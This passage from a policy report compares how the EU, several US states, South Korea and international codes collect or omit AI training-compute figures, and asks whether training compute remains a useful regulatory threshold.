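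Article 78 of the AI Act makes the information that the Commission gathers confidential, but it lets the Commission and member states share that information with regulators in other countries where necessary, if they have a confidentiality arrangement that gives adequate protection. The EU would therefore not need to amend the Act before sending compute figures to a Korean regulator, for example. It would need the arrangement, a reason why the exchange was necessary, and a regulator with compute figures to share in return.

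The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. If a developer fails to notify it of a model, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the developer. It can also demand information, test models and order a recall. The Act doesn't require the Commission to announce its information requests, so the first ones may go unnoticed. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, so the Commission's records could still lack some well-known older models.

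### California uses the threshold but doesn't collect the number

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations stops developers from avoiding the law by training in a different number format. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The bill has no rule on synthetic data or distillation and permits no margin of error.

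A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train such a model. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's 2 × 10^26 FLOP model is probably not covered, because it did not use the 10^26 operations itself. A developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, giving the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a general safety framework and send the Office of Emergency Services summaries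 of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. None of these documents has to state the training compute.

Developers also don't have to file anything when training starts. The definition covers them once they begin a run they intend to take past 10^26, but the state may not learn about the model until its release, although a large developer might mention it earlier in a summary of internal risks. The duties don't depend on selling the model in California or anywhere else, so the law could cover a powerful model that a company keeps to itself, which the EU's notice requirement might miss.

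The penalties are modest. They are capped at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can recover them. Renting the chips for a 2 × 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $230 million at recent prices, so the maximum penalty for a violation is less than half a percent of the rental cost. The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report, but the act provides no fine if it doesn't.

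SB 53's annual review may be its most useful part for international purposes. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. It must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. A common counting rule would help with all of these. The Legislature would still have to pass any change.

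*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape SB 53 for years. It describes the law as a way of gathering evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check the claims. Public bodies have little to check on training compute, because each company decides privately whether it has passed 10^26 operations and the state receives no calculation. Several of the report's contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the result: one to the Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI.

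### New York and Illinois copy the definition

New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same words as California's law to define a frontier model and specify what compute counts. The law firm Davis Polk reports that Governor Hochul approved the original act in December 2025 on condition that the Legislature bring it closer to California's. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

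The main changes are to who receives the filings and how quickly. The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Developers must report a critical safety incident to this office within 72 hours. The office may share incident reports and risk summaries with "other governmental entities" at its discretion, whereas California names its own state bodies and the federal government as recipients. New York's wording might be broad enough to include a foreign regulator, but the documents would again contain no compute figure.

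The office can also make rules, so it could perhaps ask for training totals without a new statute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a penalty cap of $1 million per violation. Other summaries give $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, keeps the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test, and adds a filing that comes close to a declaration. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts,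 and the company renews it every year or when something material changes.

Compute is not on the statute's list of required contents, but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the Agency", on a form that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency designs. The Agency could arguably add a box for the training total and the method used. A company might object that the statute's list is complete, and the wording gives that objection some support. Still, of the three American states, Illinois would need the fewest steps to collect the figure.

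The engrossed bill, an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the Agency to publish the names of the companies that file. Each listed company would be publicly declaring that it had trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 FLOP. A foreign regulator could compare the names with its own records at no cost. The bill also sets penalties of $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information, up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties, and up to $3 million for later violations.

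### What an Illinois auditor could check

From January 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* calls this duty the first of its kind. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site without taking copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

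The SB 315 audit covers compliance with the duties on safety frameworks and transparency reports, but doesn't expressly cover training compute. However, an auditor can hardly confirm that a developer published a report for every frontier model without knowing which of its models passed 10^26 operations, which requires seeing their compute totals. On this reading, an outside auditor has an indirect reason to examine compute records, including those for models the developer considers exempt.

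The audit works only for companies that already consider themselves covered by the act. A developer whose only model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but who counted 9 × 10^25, would conclude that the act doesn't apply and would never hire an auditor. An auditor would also need a counting rule, which the act doesn't supply.

Illinois has no official list of approved auditors. It requires only that they be competent and employ or contract with people who know about frontier model safety. In California, a bill introduced in 2025, AB 1405, would have AI auditors enrol with the state. Another from the same session, SB 813, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices. A register of auditors would matter for an international scheme because a government is more likely to accept a foreign auditor's findings if someone has already vetted the auditor.

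### South Korea puts the number in a decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires developers of AI systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A presidential decree under the Act sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The decree adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how serious its risks are, so a model can exceed 10^26 FLOP and still not be covered.

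Developers submit their risk work rather than a compute total. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative in Korea to handle the submission. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year. A $20,000 fine won't deter a frontier developer, although the developer may care about its relations with the ministry.

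The arrangement's one advantage is that the government can change the threshold by amending the decree, whereas in California the Legislature has to amend the statute.

### One developer, two models

A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in annual revenue releases two models, Finch and Heron, in spring 2027. Finch took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Heron took 2 × 10^26. The company offers both in Europe, the United States and South Korea, and uses them internally.

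| Who | What they learn about Finch (5 × 10^25) | What they learn about Heron (2 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The planned total and the method, probably before training | The planned total and the method, probably before training |
| California | Nothing | Risk summaries and any critical incidents, without a total |
| New York | Nothing | Much the same as California, with faster incident reports |
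| Illinois | Nothing, unless the auditor checks whether it is exempt | The company's identity and owners, risk summaries, incidents, and from 2028 a redacted audit report |
| South Korea | Nothing | Results of its risk management, if the decree's other conditions are met |
| US federal government | Nothing under a compute rule | Incident reports, if a state passes them on |
| The public | Its name, if the Commission lists it | Its name, if the Commission lists it, and a transparency report without a total |

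No regulator outside Europe receives a report on Finch, because the other laws by design cover only larger models. Most of the models in the Commission's files would therefore have no counterpart in other regulators' files.

Five authorities would have a file on Heron, but only the Commission's would contain a compute figure, so the other four could not compare figures with it. They could at most check whether the company had treated the model as covered. Even this would help. If the Commission held a notice for 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP and Illinois had no disclosure statement from the company, regulators would have reason to ask why.

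A company might report a model to the Commission but not under the American statutes, and still be truthful in both places. Suppose a third model, Swift, took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and another 3 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data. Under the Commission's counting rule, its total is 1.2 × 10^26. The American statutes mention the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not synthetic data, so the company could reasonably count 9 × 10^25 there and file nothing about Swift.

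The penalties for not reporting also differ greatly. The developer could face a European fine of up to 3% of its turnover, or $60 million, for failing to notify regulators about Heron, while California could recover at most $1 million for a missing report. A company that wanted to conceal a training run would therefore worry more about the European fine, provided it planned to sell the model in Europe.

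### The federal rule that never took effect

The US government once planned to collect these figures itself. Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President obtain information from industry for national defence. The order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, a thousand times lower than the general threshold, because legislators and officials worried that a much smaller model could help someone design a pathogen.

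In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. American companies would have told the Bureau whether they had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. They would also have reported computing clusters with very fast networks and a capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or half as many at 8 bits. The Bureau would then have sent questions about security, safety tests and the ownership of the model's parameters, and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

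The proposed rule would have been a better basis for international exchange than anything in American law now. It covered both planned and completed training, and it covered hardware as well as models, so officials could have checked one against the other. Its weak point was the counting rule, which left open matters such as synthetic data that the Commission's guidelines later tried to settle.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the Bureau never issued a final rule. No known federal rule now requires developers to declare a model's training compute. A future President could probably order such reports again under the Defense Production Act if Congress keeps the relevant powers in force. Companies might, however, challenge the Act's use for routine reporting in peacetime.

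### Washington and the state laws

The federal government has put more effort into limiting the state laws than into replacing them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

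An executive order can't repeal a state statute; only a court ruling, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation can displace one. New York completed the RAISE Act and Illinois passed SB 315 after the December order, and in November 2026 Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement SB 53. The order had evidently not stopped the states by then. A federal law could still end all three regimes quickly, and SB 53 itself gives way wherever federal law overrides it.

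Each state act also lets state officials recognise a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are equivalent or stricter. A developer can then comply with the federal rules instead. In Illinois, the federal rules must also require equivalent independent audits. These clauses are a small working example of one government accepting another's reporting rules in place of its own. None of them covers compute figures or foreign regulators, but a legislature could extend them.

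### China, the United Kingdom and Japan

No Chinese, British or Japanese law is known to require developers to report training compute above a set threshold.

China imposes many other filing duties. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company whose public service could shape opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can also require it to explain the source, type and size of its training data. If they also knew the parameter counts, they could make rough estimates of training compute for many models. These would still be the officials' own estimates, not declarations that a company has signed and can be punished for falsifying.

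Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with the developers, who may tell it about their training compute but have no statutory duty to do so. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that calls for companies to cooperate with government policy but carries no fines.

The United States and China therefore have no routinely collected compute declarations to exchange, even if their new dialogue on AI turned to the subject. Each government would first have to require its companies to report, or agree to send estimates instead.

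## Which firms and states have accepted which rules?

Most large American and European developers have accepted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text whose documentation form includes a field for training compute. xAI accepted one of the code's three chapters, but not the one that contains the form. Meta and the major Chinese developers have accepted none of it. Governments have agreed to even less, since neither the Council of Europe's AI convention nor the G7's reporting scheme collects compute figures. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not collect them either.

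### The European code, chapter by chapter

Independent experts wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, mostly those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Because developers can leave out a chapter, the code comes closer than anything else in AI regulation to testing selective adoption in practice.

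The European Commission's official list, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, had 21 full signatories on 9 September 2026, the latest known count. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and much smaller companies such as Pleias and Open Hippo. The number has fallen since August 2025, when Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported about 26 signatories. One small company, Accexible, was on the list in April 2026 but had gone by September. The reason isn't public, but signatories can withdraw at any time. All the large developers that Kroet named as full signatories were still on the list in September.

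xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Its statement, quoted by Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta refused the whole code. It said the text created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act, and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

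DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and the other major Chinese developers are not on the list. The Act still applies to them if they place models on the EU market. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report on the Act's enforcement, explains that an open licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk.

### What the form says about compute

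The Transparency chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form*, which sorts information by who may see it: the Commission's AI Office, the national authorities that supervise AI products, or companies that build products on the model. The following fields concern compute.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Order of magnitude, such as 10^24 | Nothing |
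| How the developer measured or estimated it | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
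| Compute to run the finished model on a set task | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Earlier models that this one modifies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This declaration is fuller than the notice Article 52 requires. A reader with every field could estimate total training compute from the chips and again from the parameters and data, then compare both estimates with the stated figure.

The sample entries printed on the form show how that would work. They give 7.3 × 10^10 parameters, 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, 400,000 A100-days plus 200,000 H100-days, and a total of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The form's drafters clearly didn't mean these to describe one model. If a developer submitted them together, the chips would have needed to run at 86% of their peak 16-bit speed, well above the normal 20% to 60%. The parameters and data would account for only 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the total, so an official would have good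 reason to ask where the rest came from.

National authorities could do much less. They might not be able to distinguish 1.1 × 10^25 from 4 × 10^25, since both have the order of magnitude 10^25, and they do not see the chip-days or the exact number of parameters.

The form asks developers to describe their own method of counting compute, though the Commission may later set a rule by delegated act. The field for earlier models covers only general-purpose models that were already on the market and that the developer modified or fine-tuned, so a teacher model that the developer never released wouldn't appear there.

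Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories of the chapter must have this documentation ready when they place a model on the market, keep it up to date, and keep old versions for ten years. They have to give an item to the Commission's AI Office only if it sends a request stating the legal basis and purpose, and only if the item is strictly necessary for its work. National authorities have to request documentation through the AI Office. The chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the documentation, but doesn't commit them to it.

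The form is most useful for models too small to trigger the compulsory notice. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold for systemic risk, so its developer doesn't have to notify anyone, but a developer that is a signatory will still have recorded the total. Many open models are exempt from this record-keeping unless they pose systemic risk.

### What xAI left out

xAI declined to sign the Transparency chapter, so it has not committed to using the common form, but it must still document the computation used for training. The AI Act requires this of developers of general-purpose models, and those above 10^25 FLOP must also send the Commission their total. The Safety and Security chapter, which xAI did sign, has its own documentation requirements for models with systemic risk.

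The Commission mainly loses the ability to compare companies' records. OpenAI and Google have promised to record chip-days by chip type, energy in megawatt-hours and compute to two significant figures. xAI has made no such promise. It could fill in the same form or submit a differently organised file that meets the Act's more general wording. In the second case, an official would have to work out whether "training time" covered the same period as in the other companies' files.

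This matters more for xAI than for most companies. xAI trained Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, and is the only large developer that signed part of the code but not the part with the compute field.

### What a signature is worth

A full signatory can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the main duties for general-purpose models. In its guidelines, the European Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the code, and says it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. These benefits are modest, because the code includes a warning that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Commission decides case by case whether to lower a fine.

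A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit only for the duties in that chapter. xAI can rely on the code for safety and security but has to show by other means that it meets the rules on documentation and copyright. Meta has to do this for all of these duties. Under the guidelines, such companies are expected to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance in a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code's measures. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

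Companies that reject the code are therefore still measured against it. A gap analysis against the Transparency chapter would have to address the compute fields, so Meta could give the AI Office much the same information as Google but have to do more paperwork. However, the Commission cites gap analysis only as an example of what a company might do.

The Commission made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, reports that the Office expected recipients to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Arab48 reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Since only xAI and the 21 full signatories have signed any of the code, at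 least nine recipients must have signed nothing. A request doesn't mean that the Commission suspects a breach.

Updates to the code may also complicate the choice of whether to sign. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027, and will invite signatories to sign any updated text. A company that preferred the old version could presumably stay with it, at least for a while. Officials would then have to deal with differences in which version companies had signed, as well as which chapters.

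Two developments would narrow the choice of which rules to accept. The Commission can approve a code by implementing act, which gives it general validity throughout the EU. And once European standards bodies produce a harmonised standard, developers that follow it will get a legal presumption of conformity, which is stronger than anything the code offers. Such a standard would be better than the code for setting a common way of counting compute, since companies would gain more by following it.

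### A convention that lets states choose how to treat companies

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign, though a signature alone doesn't bind a state to carry out the treaty. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no compute threshold and doesn't require training compute to be reported.

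The convention's main duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other private companies, but it can choose how. It submits a declaration stating either that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or that it will take "other appropriate measures". It can change the declaration later.

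The list of parties to the convention doesn't show what AI developers in each country have to do. One state could pass a law requiring every developer to carry out the convention's risk assessments, while another could publish guidance and encourage companies to follow it, and both could be full parties. The second state would have to defend its guidance as appropriate, because the convention doesn't permit it to do nothing.

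The flexibility probably made it easier for the United States to sign, since the US government reportedly opposed automatic coverage of private companies during the negotiations. The same clause would be much more damaging in a treaty on training compute, because private companies do nearly all frontier training. A state that promised to report on its public laboratories and take "appropriate measures" about everyone else might have almost nothing to report.

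The convention also lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. Parties must still report periodically to one another on how they have implemented it, including their approach to private companies. This gives governments an existing channel for reporting, though it was designed for descriptions of policy rather than figures.

More recent attempts at international agreement have divided states in a similar way. On 21 September 2026, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. According to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and Russia did not sign. Nearly all the companies that train at the largest scale are based in the United States or China. The EU is still seeking a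 global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Brussels has so far failed to persuade Trump.

### The G7's questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima Process. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Developers answer a common questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

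About 20 organisations reported in the first round, in spring 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with several Japanese technology and telecoms companies that train much smaller models or mainly use models built by others. The questionnaire has no field for training compute. A company could volunteer a figure in its written answers, but it would not necessarily be comparable with other companies' figures.

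Unlike the European code, the framework is international, so developers in Tokyo and San Francisco answer the same questions. Adding a question about compute would be technically easy, and the OECD could borrow the European wording. But the answers are public, so developers would be giving their competitors what they now give the AI Office in confidence. Without a confidential channel, the new question might reduce the number of companies that take part.

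### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Accord is under 400 words and has four substantive points, none of which involves reporting training compute. Companies should have strong internal controls for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that their systems don't hack others "in unintended ways". Internal teams and an independent outside auditor should oversee this, and the companies should meet regularly.

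The Accord isn't legally enforceable, though Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) notes that its text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law. After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House said that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, and had committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes softer wording on boards of directors: the companies "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the same January date.

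An auditor who monitors model safety might well want to know how much compute went into a model. If companies chose to share that figure with their auditors, the Accord could produce a set of checked compute totals as a side effect. Nothing announced so far requires companies to share it, and the auditors would have no duty to pass the totals on to a government.

The Accord and the European code share fewer signatories than one might expect. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event but did not sign the Accord.

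| Company | Transparency chapter | Copyright chapter | Safety and Security chapter | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Nvidia | No | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have accepted everything in the table, so an international scheme that required companies to have signed both texts would start with three members.

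### How many developers publish the figure

Developers can also publish their training compute without signing anything, but very few do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, nine of them about computing resources. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used for the final training run of their flagship model, and neither company trains models on the scale of OpenAI's or Google's.

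Seven companies in the index are full signatories of the European code. Two of them disclosed their training compute, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI) didn't. None of the six remaining companies in the index disclosed it. The sample is too small to show that signing has any effect, and there is little reason to expect one, because the code keeps the compute fields confidential. Wan and colleagues find that signatories score slightly higher overall, but mostly because they say more about matters such as usage policies. One of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, was vice-chair of the group that wrote the code's Transparency chapter, so he had no obvious motive to play down its effect.

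The trend is discouraging, though hard to measure precisely. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. These averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed the questions in 2025 and added companies that disclose very little. Comparing individual companies over time is more informative. Wan and colleagues list the change from 2024 for six companies, and all six scored lower, with Meta losing 29 points and Mistral 37. Mistral now has one of the three lowest scores, although it signed the Transparency chapter.

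AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is the clearest example for compute. In 2024 it disclosed that its flagship model had taken 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. No one has reported any harm from that disclosure. In 2025 the company disclosed no such figure, although it remained among the three most transparent companies in the index.

The 2024 improvement came largely because the index's researchers invited companies to submit standardised reports. Several revealed their FLOP totals and hardware for the first time. In 2025 the researchers asked again, but some important companies didn't submit reports, and the team had to collect public information on six of them itself. A common form can evidently get companies to disclose figures they would not otherwise have bothered to publish, but without a duty to report, they can stop within a year.

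Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP contains only one total reported by a developer. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have less excuse than other developers for not disclosing totals, because the Forum has published a method for counting training compute. The index covers five members, and none disclosed the total compute used in its flagship model's final training run.

### Why uptake is so uneven

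Compliance costs do little to explain which firms accepted which rules. A developer has to estimate its training compute to plan the run, and above 10^25 FLOP it has to report the figure anyway. Small companies with a fraction of Meta's legal staff have signed the whole code. xAI did the opposite of what a company trying to save money would do when it accepted the Safety and Security chapter, which involves continuous risk assessment and expensive cybersecurity, and turned down the chapter that consists mainly of filling in a form.

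Secrecy is a good explanation for the lack of public figures. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have agreed to keep compute records for the AI Office, but none publishes the total. The form's drafters seem to have taken the concern seriously, since they gave national authorities only rounded figures and downstream companies nothing. But secrecy doesn't explain refusals to sign the code very well, because a company that doesn't sign must still document its compute under the Act and show the records to the AI Office when asked. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes disclosure mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise it. That fits the wide spread of scores, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI, but doesn't explain why the companies choose so differently. Wan and colleagues find that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose much more than those selling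 to consumers, which suggests that corporate customers ask for it.

Meta says it objects to the general-purpose code because of legal risk, and its behaviour is partly consistent with this. It signed the Accord, which Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted and which no court can enforce. However, it also signed a second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, which supports binding duties with fines of up to 3% of turnover. Meta therefore does not oppose all European codes, and must object more strongly to something in the general-purpose code. Its public statements are too general to show whether that is the copyright chapter, the safety chapter or the documentation.

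For Chinese developers, rivalry between governments may matter more than anything in the text. None of them signed the labelling code either, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site. About 190 organisations had signed it by August 2026, and the only Chinese company the article names among them is the computer maker Lenovo. The article argues that developers that sign and expand in Europe could trigger Chinese restrictions on sending the parameters of advanced models abroad, while those that stay out face higher compliance costs and lose influence over the rules. This is one commentator's reading, and no developer has confirmed it. The article also misstates the EU's test for systemic risk. It says that the duties apply to advanced Chinese models with 70 billion parameters or more, but the presumption depends on compute, and a dense model of that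 size would reach 10^25 FLOP only after training on about 24 trillion tokens.

xAI's case comes closest to an objection to a specific clause, because the company singled out copyright. Its complaint about the rest was vaguer, and it never mentioned training compute. The Transparency chapter puts the compute fields on the same form as questions about where the training data came from, how the developer obtained the rights to it and how it screened for illegal content. A developer that is in dispute with publishers might well be wary of those questions while having no objection to giving a FLOP total. The code offers no way to accept one without the other, since the smallest unit that a company can sign is a chapter.

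## Is one model's training total still the right thing to report?

Regulators can still reasonably use a model's total training compute to decide which models to look at first. But the total has become a poor guide to what a model can do, and a worse one to how much compute went into developing it. The clearest evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks in 2025 although it probably took less compute to train.

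### A better model from a smaller run

Before GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why OpenAI probably used far less. The exact figures are uncertain, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute in total than GPT-4.5.

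The explanation is post-training, the work a developer does on a model after its main training run, called pre-training. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found better ways to use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because post-training had been so small.

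Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a developer that spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the developer would get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and the true figure depends on the benchmark.

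OpenAI did not use less compute overall. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of the company's spending, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and was on track to spend about $9 billion in 2025. A regulator that collected only each model's training total would have seen a fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 while spending on research computing nearly doubled.

Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

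This gap may be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further reinforcement learning would then noticeably increase the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI is not known to have published a total that would confirm or refute this.

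### How much training compute a developer can save

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to get more capability per FLOP. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects estimates for others. The table applies these estimates, and Epoch AI's figure in the first row, to a model that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Total needed instead |
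|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | About 10 times less pre-training | About 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Reusing an existing model, for instance as a teacher | Up to about 10 times | 10^25 or more |
| Enlarging a trained model and training it further | 20% to 76% | 2.4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | About 100 times | About 10^24 |
| Using 100,000 to 1 million times more per answer, for maths and coding | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^22 to 10^23 |

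The range is very wide, and the individual figures are unreliable. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that most come from experiments that were not designed to measure savings. The techniques also overlap, so multiplying their savings together would overstate the combined effect.

The last two rows need particular care, because the developer saves on training and then pays for every answer. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, one that uses a million times as much compute costs $1,000. Nobody would run a public chatbot that way, but a user looking for one serious flaw in a bank's software might well pay $1,000, and regulators worry about that sort of use.

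*Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* separates two uses of this extra compute. If developers spend it when customers use a model, it could undermine rules based on training thresholds. If they spend it during training, for instance to generate better data, the effects are more ambiguous. The European counting rule counts some of the compute spent during training, because it includes the generation of private synthetic data, but no rulebook counts the compute spent when customers use a model.

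### Hooker's objection and the case for a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, raised this objection early, in 2024. In a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, she wrote that "many improvements dramatically improve performance but are currently completely ignored by compute thresholds". Reasoning models had not yet appeared, and no known model had passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of that year.

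Later evidence has mostly supported her on capability. Erben and colleagues, who defend thresholds, acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They add that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

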